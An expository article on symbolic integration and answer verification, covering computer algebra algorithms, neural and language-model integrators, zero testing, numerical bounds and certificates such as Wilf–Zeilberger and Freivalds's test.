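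In the Julia package, the meaning of an unevaluated integral depends on whether error-catching is on. By default it is on, and the package returns an unsupported integral unevaluated. SciML's *Risch Method* shows that the same input raises an error when error-catching is off.

Blake's prototype returns an antiderivative, a certificate that no elementary one exists, or "failed". For arcsin(x√(1 − x²)) it returns "failed" because it can't verify that its list of candidate logarithms is complete. Blake then proves by hand that the integral isn't elementary. "No" would therefore have been the correct answer, but the program was right not to give it without verifying the list.

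### Formulas about real numbers

Collins developed cylindrical algebraic decomposition, a decision procedure for statements about real numbers made from polynomial equations and inequalities with "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". If a statement has free variables, the procedure finds the conditions on them that make the statement true.

One example is the question of which values of b give x² + bx + 1 = 0 a real solution. The number of real solutions can change only where b² − 4 is zero, so the procedure divides the b-axis into five pieces, the points −2 and 2 and the three intervals around them. For b < −2, the two solutions trace two curves in the plane. These curves, the area between them and the areas above and below make five cells. From left to right, the other pieces have three, one, three and five cells above them, for a total of 17.

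The sign of x² + bx + 1 never changes within a cell, so testing one sample point determines the sign throughout that cell. The polynomial has a real root when b ≤ −2 or b ≥ 2 and none when −2 < b < 2, so a solution exists exactly when b² ≥ 4. A single test, for example at b = 0 and x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1, rules out a solution for all of the infinitely many pairs (b, x) with −2 < b < 2.

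*A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (Shafiq, England and Zaidi, 2025) illustrates how much the order of the variables matters, using the polynomials x³y + 4x² + xy and −x² + 2xy − 1. If the procedure cuts the x-axis first, it needs only one cut, at zero. On each side of zero, the polynomials vanish along two curves that never meet, which makes five cells per side. The line x = 0 contains three more, for a total of 13.

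If the procedure cuts the y-axis first, it needs cuts at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The eleven pieces give 7, 9, 11, 9, 7, 3, 7, 9, 11, 9 and 7 cells, 89 in total. Both decompositions are correct, but the second has almost seven times as many cells to build and test.

The quantifiers in a question fix part of the order of the variables, and the user or the program has to choose the rest. Shafiq and colleagues know of no exact way to find the best order other than trying them all. Programs use rules of thumb, and since 2014 researchers have also trained machine-learning models to choose. A bad choice wastes time but doesn't make the answer wrong, so the model doesn't have to be reliable.

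Even with a good order, the computation required in the worst case grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables n, roughly like 2^(2^n). That is 256 for three variables, 65,536 for four and over four billion for five. The procedure always finishes eventually, but it may take longer than a lifetime, and stopping it early gives no answer.

### One algorithm, two programs

In 2008, Kevin Charlwood published fifty integrals chosen to defeat the computer algebra systems of the day. Blake ran them through FriCAS and through a 2014 version of AXIOM, the system that FriCAS descends from. Both use an integrator that Bronstein wrote in the late 1980s, but Waldek Hebisch has since substantially improved FriCAS's version.

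FriCAS found correct antiderivatives for 49 of the 50 and returned the other, arcsin(x√(1 − x²)), unevaluated. That function has no elementary antiderivative. AXIOM found 35, stopped with an error on 12, and gave wrong answers to three. Two of the wrong answers used the wrong branch of the arctangent, and the third had an error that no choice of branch could fix.

A completeness theorem applies to an algorithm, and a program that implements the algorithm can still give wrong answers. Blake found three wrong answers from AXIOM by differentiating them. This check can't catch a wrong answer of "not elementary" because there is no formula to differentiate.

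## Answers from learned models

A *learned model* is a neural network trained on examples. When it integrates a function, no proven algorithm guarantees that its answer is correct. It can still be useful, because a computer algebra system can check the answer by differentiating it and comparing the result with the integrand.

### Integration as translation

Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, treated integration as a translation problem, with the integrand as the source text and the antiderivative as the translation. They used a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, which takes one sequence of symbols as input and produces another.

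To turn a formula into a sequence for the network, Lample and Charton put each operation before the things it applies to, so 2 + 3 × (5 + 2) becomes + 2 × 3 + 5 2. This notation needs no brackets because each operation takes a fixed number of arguments. The network outputs its answer one symbol at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next symbol based on the integrand and the symbols already output. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen symbols gives the probability of the whole formula.

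Always taking the most probable next symbol produces a single answer, whereas a method called beam search produces several. With a beam of ten, the program keeps the ten most probable partial formulas, extends each by a symbol, and again keeps the ten most probable. Lample and Charton checked every finished candidate by differentiation and counted a problem as solved if any candidate passed.

To train the network, they generated millions of integrands with known antiderivatives in three ways. The forward method generates a random function and integrates it with SymPy, so it only yields problems that SymPy can already solve. The backward method generates a random function and differentiates it, as Desmond later did for his catalogue. This method rarely produces a simple integrand like x³ sin x, because the antiderivative is a long formula that a random generator is unlikely to produce. The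 third method uses integration by parts. If F and G have derivatives f and g, and the integral of fG is already in the collection, then the integral of Fg is FG minus the integral of fG. The backward method supplied 40 million pairs and the other two supplied 20 million each.

On new problems from the same generators as the training data, the networks' first answers were right 93.6% to 98.4% of the time. With fifty candidates, the range was 96.2% to 99.7%. Lample and Charton also compared a network with commercial systems on 500 backward problems. Mathematica solved 84.0% with a limit of 30 seconds per problem, and the limit accounted for about a fifth of its failures. Maple solved 67.4% and Matlab 65.2%. The network's first answer was right for 98.4% of the problems and usually took less than a second.

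One of the problems that defeated Mathematica was

(16x³ − 42x² + 2x) / √(−16x⁸ + 112x⁷ − 204x⁶ + 28x⁵ − x⁴ + 1).

The network returned arcsin(4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²). Mathematica could also find this after Lample and Charton rewrote the expression under the root as 1 − (4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²)².

### Where the test problems came from

The networks did far worse on problems from a different generator. Even with fifty candidates, a network trained only on forward examples solved just 17.2% of the backward problems. One trained only on backward examples solved 27.5% of the forward problems and failed on integrands as simple as x⁵ sin x. Lample and Charton attribute this to formula length. Backward integrands averaged 70 symbols and their antiderivatives 21, while forward integrands averaged 19 and their antiderivatives 50. A network trained on backward examples therefore learns that integration makes formulas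 shorter. Training on all three kinds of example raised the score on forward problems to 94.3%.

Even the scores on familiar kinds of problem may be too high. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) points out that many of the generated examples are nearly the same apart from their coefficients, so a test problem may have a close copy in the training data.

Davis (2019), in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*, called the result impressive but the claim to outperform Mathematica "very much overstated". The comparison used only backward problems, which are mostly very long integrands with much shorter antiderivatives. Davis saw no practical use that would produce many such problems, and therefore thought Mathematica's developers had little reason to work on them. The network also accepted only one variable, so it could not integrate 1/(x² + a²), a standard textbook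 exercise.

Davis's next objection concerned simplification. The complicated integrand sin²(e^(e^x)) + cos²(e^(e^x)) equals 1, so its antiderivative is x. None of the three generators was likely to produce such a problem. Charton told Davis that the system did no simplification at that stage and could not have solved it. Davis thought adding a simplifier would be an easy fix.

Davis also objected that the network always gives an answer. If an integrand made by differentiating a random function is changed slightly, it almost certainly has no elementary antiderivative, but the network will still output one, which will be wrong. On random complicated integrands, Davis expected the network to be wrong nearly every time, while Mathematica would return no answer or run out of time. This is a strong argument against using the network on its own. With the derivative check, the user would get no answer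 instead of a wrong one, though Davis notes that comparing two very complicated expressions takes a powerful simplifier.

### Small changes, wrong answers

In *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, Welleck, West and colleagues (2021) tested Lample and Charton's released network, the one trained on all three kinds of example. They began with simple functions and coefficients up to 100, a range the training data covered. The network correctly integrated 30 cos(39x), but for 17 cos(83x) it gave (1/17) sin(83x) instead of (17/83) sin(83x). Its first answer was wrong for 28.2% of functions of the form k₁ cos(k₂x) and 45.5% of those of the form k₁x⁴². It made no mistakes on k₁x, where it only had to divide by two.

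Welleck and colleagues then added together functions that the network could integrate separately. The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so a student who can integrate each function can integrate their sum. But for sums of two powers of x, the network's first answer was wrong 84.9% of the time. For x²⁰⁹ + x⁷⁶⁴ it gave x²⁰⁵/205. For sums of problems from the original validation set, the failure rate was 15.0% with two terms and 79.2% with four. The network also failed more often on longer formulas, with a failure rate of 1.6% on problems with up to 15 operations, the limit in its training data, and 59.2% on those with 35.

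Checking more candidates reduces failures but takes longer. For the sums of two powers, allowing fifty candidates only reduced the failure rate from 84.9% to 70.8%. Checking one candidate for each of 3,000 sums of powers took about five minutes, and checking fifty for each took more than two hours. Bruno Buchberger, in the conference volume *SCML-2026* (Buchberger, Charton and colleagues, 2026), argues that speed comparisons between a trained network and an exact algorithm should include the time spent on checking. For some algebraic problems, he says, the check may take as long as computing the answer exactly.

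A check can also pick out a correct answer from those of several unreliable models. Kubota, Tokuoka and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic integration by integrating learning models with different strengths and weaknesses*, trained eight networks and kept whichever answer had the right derivative. The best single network solved 98.80% of their test problems, and the eight together solved 99.79%. However, the researchers built the test and training problems in the same way, so these figures don't show how the networks would do on Welleck's kind of test.

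*Func-JEPA* (2026) gives a more recent result for Lample and Charton's network. The network solved 68.7% of 300 integrals, many with larger coefficients than those in its training data, and 27 of 30 harder integrals that need substitution or integration by parts. SymPy solved 99.3% of the first group and all of the second.

### Letting a model choose the method

A learned model can also help without writing any part of the answer. Maple has 13 integration methods and normally tries them in a fixed order until one works. In *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms*, Barket, England and Gerhard (2025) trained a model to choose the order for each integrand. It first predicts which methods will succeed, then ranks them by how short their answers are likely to be. On 70,000 new examples, it picked the best method almost 90% of the time. It also did better than Maple's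 own selection on problems that Maple's developer uses for testing, which is stronger evidence because those problems didn't come from the generators that produced the training data.

An accuracy of 90% would be unacceptable if the model wrote the antiderivatives itself, but it only ranks Maple's methods for finding them, so a bad choice means a longer wait or a clumsier formula. If the model wrongly predicts that a method will fail, it moves that method down the list but doesn't remove it. The answer still comes from one of Maple's own routines, so it is as reliable as those routines, which can have bugs.

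The same is true of models that choose the variable order in cylindrical algebraic decomposition. Shafiq and colleagues describe the first attempt, which used 7,001 problems in three variables. The model chose among three rules of thumb for each problem and did better than any one rule used on every problem. Researchers later noticed that one of the six possible orders was best far more often than the others in this dataset, so models trained on it may choose badly on other problems. A bad choice only slows the computation, whereas Lample and Charton's unrepresentative training data led their network to write wrong formulas.

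In an approach between these two uses, a model chooses each step of a calculation and conventional software carries it out. In *AlphaIntegrator* (2024), for example, the model might choose to integrate by parts, and a symbolic engine then does the algebra. A poor choice can lead to a dead end, but any answer the system reaches is correct if the engine's rules are correct. Barket and colleagues describe a similar model that made SymPy's step-by-step integrator more than twice as fast.

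### Language models on hard integrals

In 2019, Davis saw no reason to think that neural networks would replace symbolic mathematics systems in the foreseeable future. That looks much less certain now, because large language models, which learn from huge amounts of general text, can solve many integrals that computer algebra systems can't.

*ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2025) measured how well this ability holds up when a problem changes slightly. It expanded a set of 100 problems, 30 of them integrals, to 35,368 by adding symbols, changing numbers or inserting complicated expressions equal to 1. The models' average success rate fell from 74.6% on the originals to 46.8% on the full set. The strongest models lost much less. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, fell from 95% to 78.1%, while the older GPT-4o fell from 40% to 16.8%. SymPy solved 39.2% of the full set. Running code helped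 GPT-4o a great deal but did not improve the best models' results.

The same group, at the Technion in Israel, has since built a system that combines a language model with computer algebra. The model proposes an answer to an integral, and the computer algebra system tests whether the answer's derivative equals the integrand. If the symbolic test is inconclusive, the system compares numerical values to high precision, so some of the answers it accepts have only numerical support. If the answer fails, the system sends that result back to the model, which tries again. If it still fails, the model proposes a way to transform the integral, the computer algebra system checks that the transformation is valid, and the model solves the new version.

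*Generate, Verify, Refine* (Belyy, Zuriel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the feedback step with the integral of x⁷ cos(x⁴). The model first proposes ¼x⁴ sin(x⁴), whose derivative is x⁷ cos(x⁴) + x³ sin(x⁴). On the next attempt it adds ¼ cos(x⁴), which removes the extra term from the derivative.

An example of a transformation is the integral from 0 to 2 of

1 / (√x · (1 + √(x(2 − x)))^(3/2)).

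The model got this wrong even after feedback. It then proposed the substitution x = 2 sin²θ, which turns √(x(2 − x)) into 2 sin θ cos θ. Since 1 + 2 sin θ cos θ = (sin θ + cos θ)², the fractional power disappears, leaving the integral of 2√2 · cos θ/(sin θ + cos θ)³ from 0 to π/2. The model solved this version correctly, getting √2.

The group's abstract in the volume by Buchberger and colleagues gives approximate failure rates on 400 difficult integrals:

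| Model | First answer | After feedback | After transformation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 | 2% | under 1% | under 1% |
| GPT-5 | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 60% | 50% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 44% | 39% |

The best model needed little help. With feedback, it solved only a handful more integrals, and the margin of error is about one percentage point. Feedback helped correct more of the weaker models' answers, but the abstract doesn't include a comparison with simply asking the model again, so some of those gains may come from having another try.

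Belyy and colleagues have since expanded the test to about 1,500 integrals. Many come from published benchmarks, the MIT Integration Bee and two books of "almost impossible" integrals, so some of the solutions may have been in the models' training data. That could make the success rate higher than it would be on new integrals, though it wouldn't make a checked answer any less correct.

Estimated costs vary widely between models. For 100 integrals, first answers cost $56.30 with GPT 5.5 Pro, $15.90 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and $1.74 with DeepSeek V4. Running all the stages costs $52.53 with Gemini and $10.79 with DeepSeek. The reported total for GPT is $169.80, but this seems to count the first answers twice. Adding up the stages as for the other two models gives about $113.

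Putting a strong model inside a checking system can also make its answers worse. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a system in which a language model splits a problem into parts, solves them, has SymPy verify them and combines the results. On 20 problems, the system got 16, 15 and 13 right in three runs, while the language model on its own got all 20 right every time. Most of the variation came from how the model split up the problems. The test was small and evidently too easy for the model. Still, without an answer key, someone reading the plain model's answers would not have known that all 20 were correct.

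Some benchmarks rely on a language model for part of the checking. In *INTEGRALBENCH* (2025), a DeepSeek model writes the code that evaluates each symbolic answer numerically. Shalyt and colleagues used a Gemini model to translate about 9% of answers into SymPy's format, but not to judge whether they were correct. In both cases the language model must still be trusted, since a mistake in the code or the translation could change the verdict.

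### Confidence and failure

The probability a network assigns to a formula reflects the patterns in its training data, and it can be high when the formula is wrong. Welleck and colleagues had Lample and Charton's network produce 500 candidate answers for each of a set of simple exponential functions. The top candidate's probability averaged 0.92 when at least one of the 500 was correct and 0.94 when all were wrong, so a higher probability was no sign that the network had found a correct answer. Correct answers were often near the bottom of the list, with probabilities of a few in a million.

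A well-formed answer isn't good evidence either. Asked to integrate the constant −136, the network returned x² − x(x + 130) + 2x, which is well-formed but simplifies to −128x instead of −136x. Shalyt and colleagues warn that people may trust plausible-looking symbolic answers too much.

An answer can be numerically close without being right. *Func-JEPA*'s learned solver found antiderivatives that SymPy could verify for 91.7% of the 300 test integrands. But for 99.3% of them, its formula gave the integral from −π to π to within 1%. A user who checked only that integral would have accepted at least 23 formulas that SymPy had not verified.

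When none of a model's answers passes the check, the failure alone doesn't show why. The function may have no elementary antiderivative, the model may have missed an easy one, as with 17 cos(83x), or the check may have failed to confirm a correct answer. In Shalyt and colleagues' test, for instance, SymPy could not confirm that two of the five most complicated expressions for 1 were equal to 1.

A language model may also state that no elementary antiderivative exists. The derivative check can't test that claim, so the user needs a proof to check, such as the one for e^(x²).

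## Checking an antiderivative, an integral or an identity

You can check whether F is an antiderivative of f by differentiating F, subtracting f, and testing whether the difference is zero. The first two steps are mechanical, but testing for zero can be hard, and no single method works for every formula.

In the example from Belyy and colleagues, the derivative of the model's first answer to the integral of x⁷cos(x⁴) differs from the integrand by x³ sin(x⁴). At x = 1 this difference is sin 1, or about 0.841, and one non-zero value is enough to reject an answer.

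The difference can also be used to repair the answer. Subtracting an antiderivative of the difference, −¼cos(x⁴), from the answer makes the new difference x³ sin(x⁴) − x³ sin(x⁴), which is zero for every x.

Comparing an answer with the one in a textbook is less reliable, because two correct antiderivatives can look unrelated. Symbolica, a computer algebra library, gives two antiderivatives of 1/(eˣ + 1): x − log(eˣ + 1) and −2 artanh(1 + 2eˣ), where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. Both pass the derivative check because they differ only by a constant. The constant is iπ or −iπ, since artanh takes complex values for numbers above 1.

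### Deciding whether an expression is zero

In the example, the terms obviously cancel. Often they cancel only after someone applies the right identity, and a program that doesn't find that identity can't determine whether the expression equals zero.

For some classes of function, a test can always determine whether a function is zero everywhere. A polynomial is zero everywhere only if all its coefficients are zero after expansion. A similar test covers polynomials in x, sin x, cos x, sin(x²), cos(x²) and so on, with rational coefficients. Repeatedly replacing cos²(xⁿ) with 1 − sin²(xⁿ) leaves no cosine with a power above one. Laczkovich (2025), in *Schanuel’s conjecture and the roots of elementary functions*, proves that the function is zero everywhere only if every coefficient of the result is zero. So x³ sin(x⁴), whose coefficient is 1, is not zero everywhere.

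No algorithm can decide, for every elementary function, whether it is zero for all real x. Daniel Richardson proved this in *Some undecidable problems involving elementary functions of a real variable* (1968), even for functions built only from the rational numbers, π, log 2, x, eˣ, sin x and |x| by addition, subtraction, multiplication and composition.

Joel Moses's 1967 thesis sketches the proof, which starts from equations in whole numbers. Let P be a polynomial in x₁, …, xₙ with whole-number coefficients. The expression

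P² + sin²(πx₁) + … + sin²(πxₙ)

is zero only where P is zero and every xᵢ is a whole number. An algorithm that could tell whether such an expression is ever zero could therefore tell whether P = 0 has a solution in whole numbers, and no algorithm can do that for every P. When Richardson announced his result in 1966, mathematicians had proved this only for equations that also contain a power of 2 with a variable exponent. That is why his class includes log 2 and eˣ. Yuri Matiyasevich settled the case of ordinary polynomials in 1970, and, as Laczkovich notes, this made those two ingredients unnecessary.

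Richardson modified the expression so that it drops below 1 somewhere exactly when the equation has a solution, and then reduced the many variables to one. The result is a function h(x) that is positive somewhere exactly when the equation has a solution. The last step uses the absolute value to form h + |h|, which equals 2h where h is positive and zero elsewhere. This function is zero everywhere exactly when the equation has no solution, so a zero test for it would determine whether the equation has one.

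The theorem rules out a method that handles the whole class, but most individual differences F′ − f are not hard to test. The proof needs |x| or an equivalent such as √(x²). If a formula contains only exponentials and logarithms, a program can arrange them in a tower of independent functions, as the Risch algorithm does. The formula then becomes a quotient of polynomials in those functions, and it is zero only if every coefficient of the numerator is zero. The program must still test the constants that appear in the coefficients.

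### Constants and Schanuel's conjecture

Suppose one of the coefficients is 2 log(√2 + √3) − log(5 + 2√6). A computer can calculate a thousand digits and get only zeros, but this shows only that the number is extremely close to zero. Johansson (2020) explains in *Calcium* that a computation with guaranteed error bounds can prove that two numbers differ, but cannot in general prove that they are equal.

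Richardson's procedure for constants therefore runs two searches side by side. One calculates the number more and more accurately and stops if the error bounds exclude zero. The other looks for an algebraic proof that the number is zero. In the example, (√2 + √3)² = 5 + 2√6, so both terms are logarithms of the same number. Logarithms of the same number can differ by an integer multiple of 2πi, but even a rough numerical value excludes every multiple except zero.

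If the constant isn't zero, the first search will eventually stop. If it is zero, Schanuel's conjecture would guarantee that the second search finds a proof. Take n complex numbers z₁, …, zₙ whose integer multiples never add up to zero unless every multiplier is zero. The conjecture says that the 2n numbers z₁, …, zₙ, e^(z₁), …, e^(zₙ) include n that are not related by any polynomial equation with rational coefficients. Roughly, this means that exponentials and logarithms have no algebraic relations beyond those that follow from the usual laws, so if a constant is zero, there is a reason that the search can find. Number theorists expect the conjecture to be true but very hard to prove. It would imply, for instance, that no such equation relates e and π, which is also unproved.

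Karimov, Nieuwveld and colleagues stress in *Algorithmic Applications of Schanuel's Conjecture* that only the guarantee of stopping depends on the conjecture. If it is false, the procedure may run forever on some input, but any answer it gives is still correct. A user who receives "zero" or "not zero" from such a procedure doesn't need to trust the conjecture, whereas a "no" from FriCAS can depend on it. Chow writes in *What is a closed-form number?* that, according to Richardson, if the conjecture is false, some counterexample uses only numbers of the kind these procedures handle.

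A program can't search forever, so Johansson's software gives up at a limit such as 4,096 binary digits, or about 1,200 decimal digits. It returns "true", "false" or "unknown". "Unknown" means the check is unfinished, so it is not evidence against the answer.

### Testing at random points

Fully expanding a polynomial can take far too long. A product of 50 brackets with two terms each may expand to 2⁵⁰ terms, about a thousand trillion, but evaluating it at one point takes only 50 additions and 49 multiplications. Testing whether such a polynomial is zero at random points is therefore much quicker.

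The Schwartz–Zippel lemma bounds the probability of error. Let P be a polynomial of total degree d that is not zero everywhere, and choose a value for each variable independently and at random from a set of N numbers. The probability that P is zero at the chosen point is at most d/N.

Consider the identity

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²,

and suppose a solver gets the last sign wrong and writes (ad − bc)². The right side minus the left is then −4abcd, which has degree four. If the checker chooses each variable from the whole numbers 0 to 99, the lemma says that the false identity passes with a probability of at most 4/100. It actually passes only if at least one variable is zero, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.94%, so the bound is nearly exact here. Three independent tests reduce the bound to 64 in a million. Choosing from a million numbers instead of a hundred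 reduces it to four in a million with a single test.

The bound holds for every polynomial of that degree, even one designed to deceive the checker, as long as the checker chooses the points after the solver has committed to an answer. The arithmetic also has to be exact, because rounding can make a very small value look like zero.

There is no comparable bound for formulas with exponentials or sines. To match functions in his catalogue of derivatives, Desmond evaluated each one at the same 60 random values of x between 0.2 and 5, with any parameters fixed at values between 0.5 and 3. He calculated to 50 digits, rounded to ten significant figures, and treated two functions as equal if all 60 results agreed. He estimates that two different functions have a probability of at most about 10⁻¹⁰ of agreeing at a random point, and so at most about 10⁻⁶⁰⁰ of agreeing at all 60.

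This estimate is much less secure than the Schwartz–Zippel bound. Desmond argues that the difference between two distinct functions of this kind is analytic, meaning smooth enough to equal a power series near each point, so its zeros are isolated. A random point is therefore very unlikely to be a zero, but the difference can still be tiny throughout the interval. For example, the hyperbolic tangent of 100x differs from 1 by less than 10⁻¹⁶ at every x between 0.2 and 5, so it would match the constant 1 at all 60 points, however the program chose them.

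Desmond also acknowledges that his estimate assumes randomly chosen points, while his program reuses one fixed set, and a function could happen to be zero at all 60. This hardly matters for a catalogue of short formulas, where nobody is trying to fool the test, but it would matter for a solver that had access to the points and was rewarded for passing. Agreement between 0.2 and 5 also doesn't guarantee agreement elsewhere. For example, √(x²) equals x for every positive x but for no negative x.

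A sensible way to check a proposed antiderivative F of f is to evaluate F′ − f at a few random points first, which rejects most wrong answers almost immediately, and then try to prove symbolically that F′ = f. If the proof attempt fails but F′ and f agree to many digits at those points, F is very probably right but unproven.

### Correct derivatives and wrong integrals

Suppose someone wants the integral of 1/(2 + cos x) from 0 to 2π. A standard antiderivative is

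F(x) = (2/√3)·arctan(tan(x/2)/√3).

F passes the derivative check, since F′ simplifies to 1/(2 + cos x). But tan 0 and tan π are both zero, so F(2π) − F(0) = 0. The integral from 0 to 2π can't be zero, because the integrand is never less than 1/3, so the integral must be at least 2π/3, or about 2.09.

F jumps at x = π, where tan(x/2) is undefined. It is close to π/√3 just to the left of π and close to −π/√3 just to the right. Evaluating an integral by subtracting endpoint values requires an antiderivative that is continuous between the limits. Applying the rule separately on each side of the jump gives π/√3 from 0 to π and the same from π to 2π, so the integral is 2π/√3, or about 3.628.

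Another remedy is to use an antiderivative without the jump:

x/√3 − (2/√3)·arctan(sin x/(2 + √3 + cos x)).

The denominator inside the arctangent is never zero, so subtracting the endpoint values gives 2π/√3 directly. The derivative check can't distinguish this formula from F, because both have the same derivative wherever F is defined.

Complex logarithms cause similar jumps. The imaginary part of the logarithm of a complex number is an angle, which programs usually keep between −π and π. When the number crosses the negative real axis, the angle jumps by 2π. Mathematicians call such a line of jumps a branch cut. Geddes illustrates the problem with

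(x⁴ − 3x² + 6)/(x⁶ − 5x⁴ + 5x² + 4),

which is positive for every real x. The integration algorithm returns an antiderivative containing the logarithm of x³ − 3x + i(x² − 2) and the logarithm of its complex conjugate. At x = √2, both of these numbers equal −√2, so both logarithms jump. Subtracting endpoint values from 1 to 2 gives −3.46, while the integral is 2.82. The two differ by exactly 2π. Maple can locate the jump at √2, and splitting the integral there gives the right value.

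The integrand must also have no pole between the limits, the condition missing from the table entry for 1/(p + qx). Confirming this can be harder than the zero test. Laczkovich considers 2 + cos x + cos(x²), which is zero only where both cosines equal −1. There, x and x² would both be odd multiples of π, which would make π rational. So 1/(2 + cos x + cos(x²)) has no poles, but only because π is irrational.

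Parameters hide conditions too. Integration rules give

(a + bx)ⁿ⁺¹/(b(n + 1))

as an antiderivative of (a + bx)ⁿ. Differentiating produces b(n + 1)(a + bx)ⁿ/(b(n + 1)), and a program that cancels the common factor reports a perfect match. But the cancellation assumes that b ≠ 0 and n ≠ −1. If n = −1, the antiderivative is (1/b)·log(a + bx), and if b = 0, it is aⁿx. A careful checker records every factor it cancels and attaches the conditions to the accepted answer.

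### Definite integrals without an antiderivative

Many definite integrals have known values even though the integrand has no elementary antiderivative. Since there is then no elementary formula to differentiate, the most direct check is to estimate the integral numerically.

Ordinary programs for numerical integration sample the integrand, compare two estimates of the area, and use the difference to guess the error. This usually works, but it can miss a narrow spike between the sample points. A rigorous bound needs some information about the whole curve. For example, e^(x²) curves upward everywhere, so a straight line joining two points on the curve lies above it between those points, and a tangent lies below it. If the area from 0 to 1 is divided into 100 equal strips, the areas under the joining lines add up to slightly more than the integral, and the areas under the tangents at the midpoints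 add up to slightly less. These totals prove that the integral is between 1.4626 and 1.4627.

The computer's rounding error also needs a bound. In ball arithmetic, which Johansson's software uses, the program stores each number with a margin of error and widens the margin at every step to cover any rounding. The true value is then certain to lie within the final margin, provided the software is correct.

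Such bounds can prove a claim wrong. In another example from Belyy and colleagues, a model gave ⅓ log 2 − 5/9, or about −0.325, for the integral of x² log(1 + x) from 0 to 1. The integrand is never negative on that interval, so the integral must be at least zero, which rules out the model's answer. The correct value is ⅔ log 2 − 5/18, or about 0.184.

If a claimed value lies within the bounds, the check proves that the value is nearly right, which is enough for someone who only needs the number, but it doesn't prove that the formula is exact. *INTEGRALBENCH* accepts numerical answers within 10⁻⁶ of the reference value, so it would accept 355/113 as π. Its check on formulas is even weaker, because it compares the value of a model's formula with the numerical answer from the same model. As described, this check would pass a formula and a number that are wrong in the same way.

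Matching more digits makes a coincidence less likely. Someone who searches a million formulas should expect to find one that matches a given number to about six digits by chance, but not one that matches it to fifty. This reasoning only rules out chance, and some near misses have a cause. The number e^(π√163) agrees with the whole number 262537412640768744 to within 10⁻¹², a match of about 30 digits, but the two are not equal.

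An integral can also agree with a simple formula to many digits without being equal to it. The integral of sin(x)/x from zero to infinity is π/2. Multiplying the integrand by sin(x/3)/(x/3) leaves the value unchanged, and so does multiplying again by the corresponding factors for 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13. With the factor for 15, the integral falls short of π/2 by about 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹. The value stays at π/2 only while the sum 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + … is at most 1, and adding 1/15 takes it above 1. A check to ten digits would miss the difference, and the seven true cases before it would make the error harder to suspect.

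### Certificates for sums and integrals

Herbert Wilf and Doron Zeilberger found a way to certify many identities exactly, including identities between sums that hold for every n and so can't be checked term by term. For example, one identity states that the binomial coefficients C(n, 0), C(n, 1), …, C(n, n) add up to 2ⁿ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If F(n, k) = C(n, k)/2ⁿ, the claim is that the sum of F(n, k) over all k is 1 for every n.

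The certificate is a single quotient of polynomials,

R(n, k) = −k/(2(n + 1 − k)).

Let G(n, k) = R(n, k)·F(n, k). The checker has to confirm that

F(n + 1, k) − F(n, k) = G(n, k + 1) − G(n, k).

When we add up both sides over all k, the right side cancels to zero, because each value of G appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and G is zero beyond both ends of the range. The sum of F is therefore the same for n + 1 as for n. It is 1 for n = 0, so it is 1 for every n.

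To confirm the equation, the checker divides both sides by F(n, k). Each side becomes (2k − n − 1)/(2(n + 1 − k)). The checker is then comparing quotients of polynomials, for which a zero test always works, so it needs neither Schanuel's conjecture nor random points.

The product R·F must be simplified before substituting k = n + 1, because F(n, k) and the denominator of R are both zero there, which leaves the product undefined. Simplifying first gives G(n, k) = −C(n, k − 1)/2ⁿ⁺¹, which equals −1/2ⁿ⁺¹ at k = n + 1. A checker that took the product to be zero because F is zero would wrongly reject the certificate.

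Bill Gosper's algorithm can find R or prove that no certificate of this form exists. If none exists, the identity may still be true but need a different proof.

The same idea works for definite integrals that depend on a parameter. One claim is that the integral of e^(−x²)·cos(2tx) over all real x equals √π·e^(−t²). Multiply the integrand by e^(t²) to get f = e^(t² − x²)·cos(2tx). The claim is now that the integral of f is √π for every t. The certificate is g = e^(t² − x²)·sin(2tx). Differentiating f with respect to t and g with respect to x gives the same result,

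(2t cos(2tx) − 2x sin(2tx))·e^(t² − x²).

Since g goes to zero as x goes to infinity in either direction, the integral of its derivative over all x is zero. So the integral of f doesn't change with t, and at t = 0 it has the well-known value √π. The proof also requires differentiating inside the integral, which is valid here because e^(−x²) shrinks so quickly. With those facts, two differentiations and a comparison prove the formula for every t, even though the integrand has no elementary antiderivative.

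## Checking an object that can be written down

Some questions ask for an object, such as a root of an equation, a counterexample to a conjecture, an arrangement of points, or an algorithm with a fixed list of steps. A checker can test whether the object meets every condition in its definition, so the solver doesn't need to supply anything else.

The arithmetic has to be exact. A calculator that shows ten digits gives the same value for 3987¹² + 4365¹² and for 4472¹², an equality that would refute Fermat's Last Theorem. The two numbers can't be equal, because 3 divides both 3987 and 4365 but not 4472.

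Exact substitution works for roots too. The square of √2 + √3 is 5 + 2√6, and squaring again gives 49 + 20√6. So √2 + √3 is a root of x⁴ − 10x² + 1, because 49 + 20√6 − 50 − 20√6 + 1 = 0. If a solver returns only the decimal 3.1463, substitution gives a small number instead of zero, but a checker can still prove that a root is nearby. Exact calculation with fractions shows that the polynomial is negative at 3.146 and positive at 3.147, so it must be zero somewhere between them.

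### Freivalds's test

Freivalds's test, named after the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, checks a claimed matrix product C = AB by comparing A(Bv) with Cv for a random column v of zeros and ones. Multiplying an n × n matrix by a column takes n² multiplications, while multiplying two such matrices by the schoolbook method takes n³. For n = 1,000, the three matrix-by-column products in one trial take at most three million multiplications, compared with a billion for the full matrix product.

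Let A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], where each inner bracket is a row. Their product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]], but suppose the solver returns C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]]. With v = (0, 1), A(Bv) is (22, 50) and Cv is (22, 51), so the test exposes the error. With v = (1, 0), both are (19, 43), and the test misses the error because v multiplies the faulty column by zero. Of the other two choices, (1, 1) exposes the error and (0, 0) misses it.

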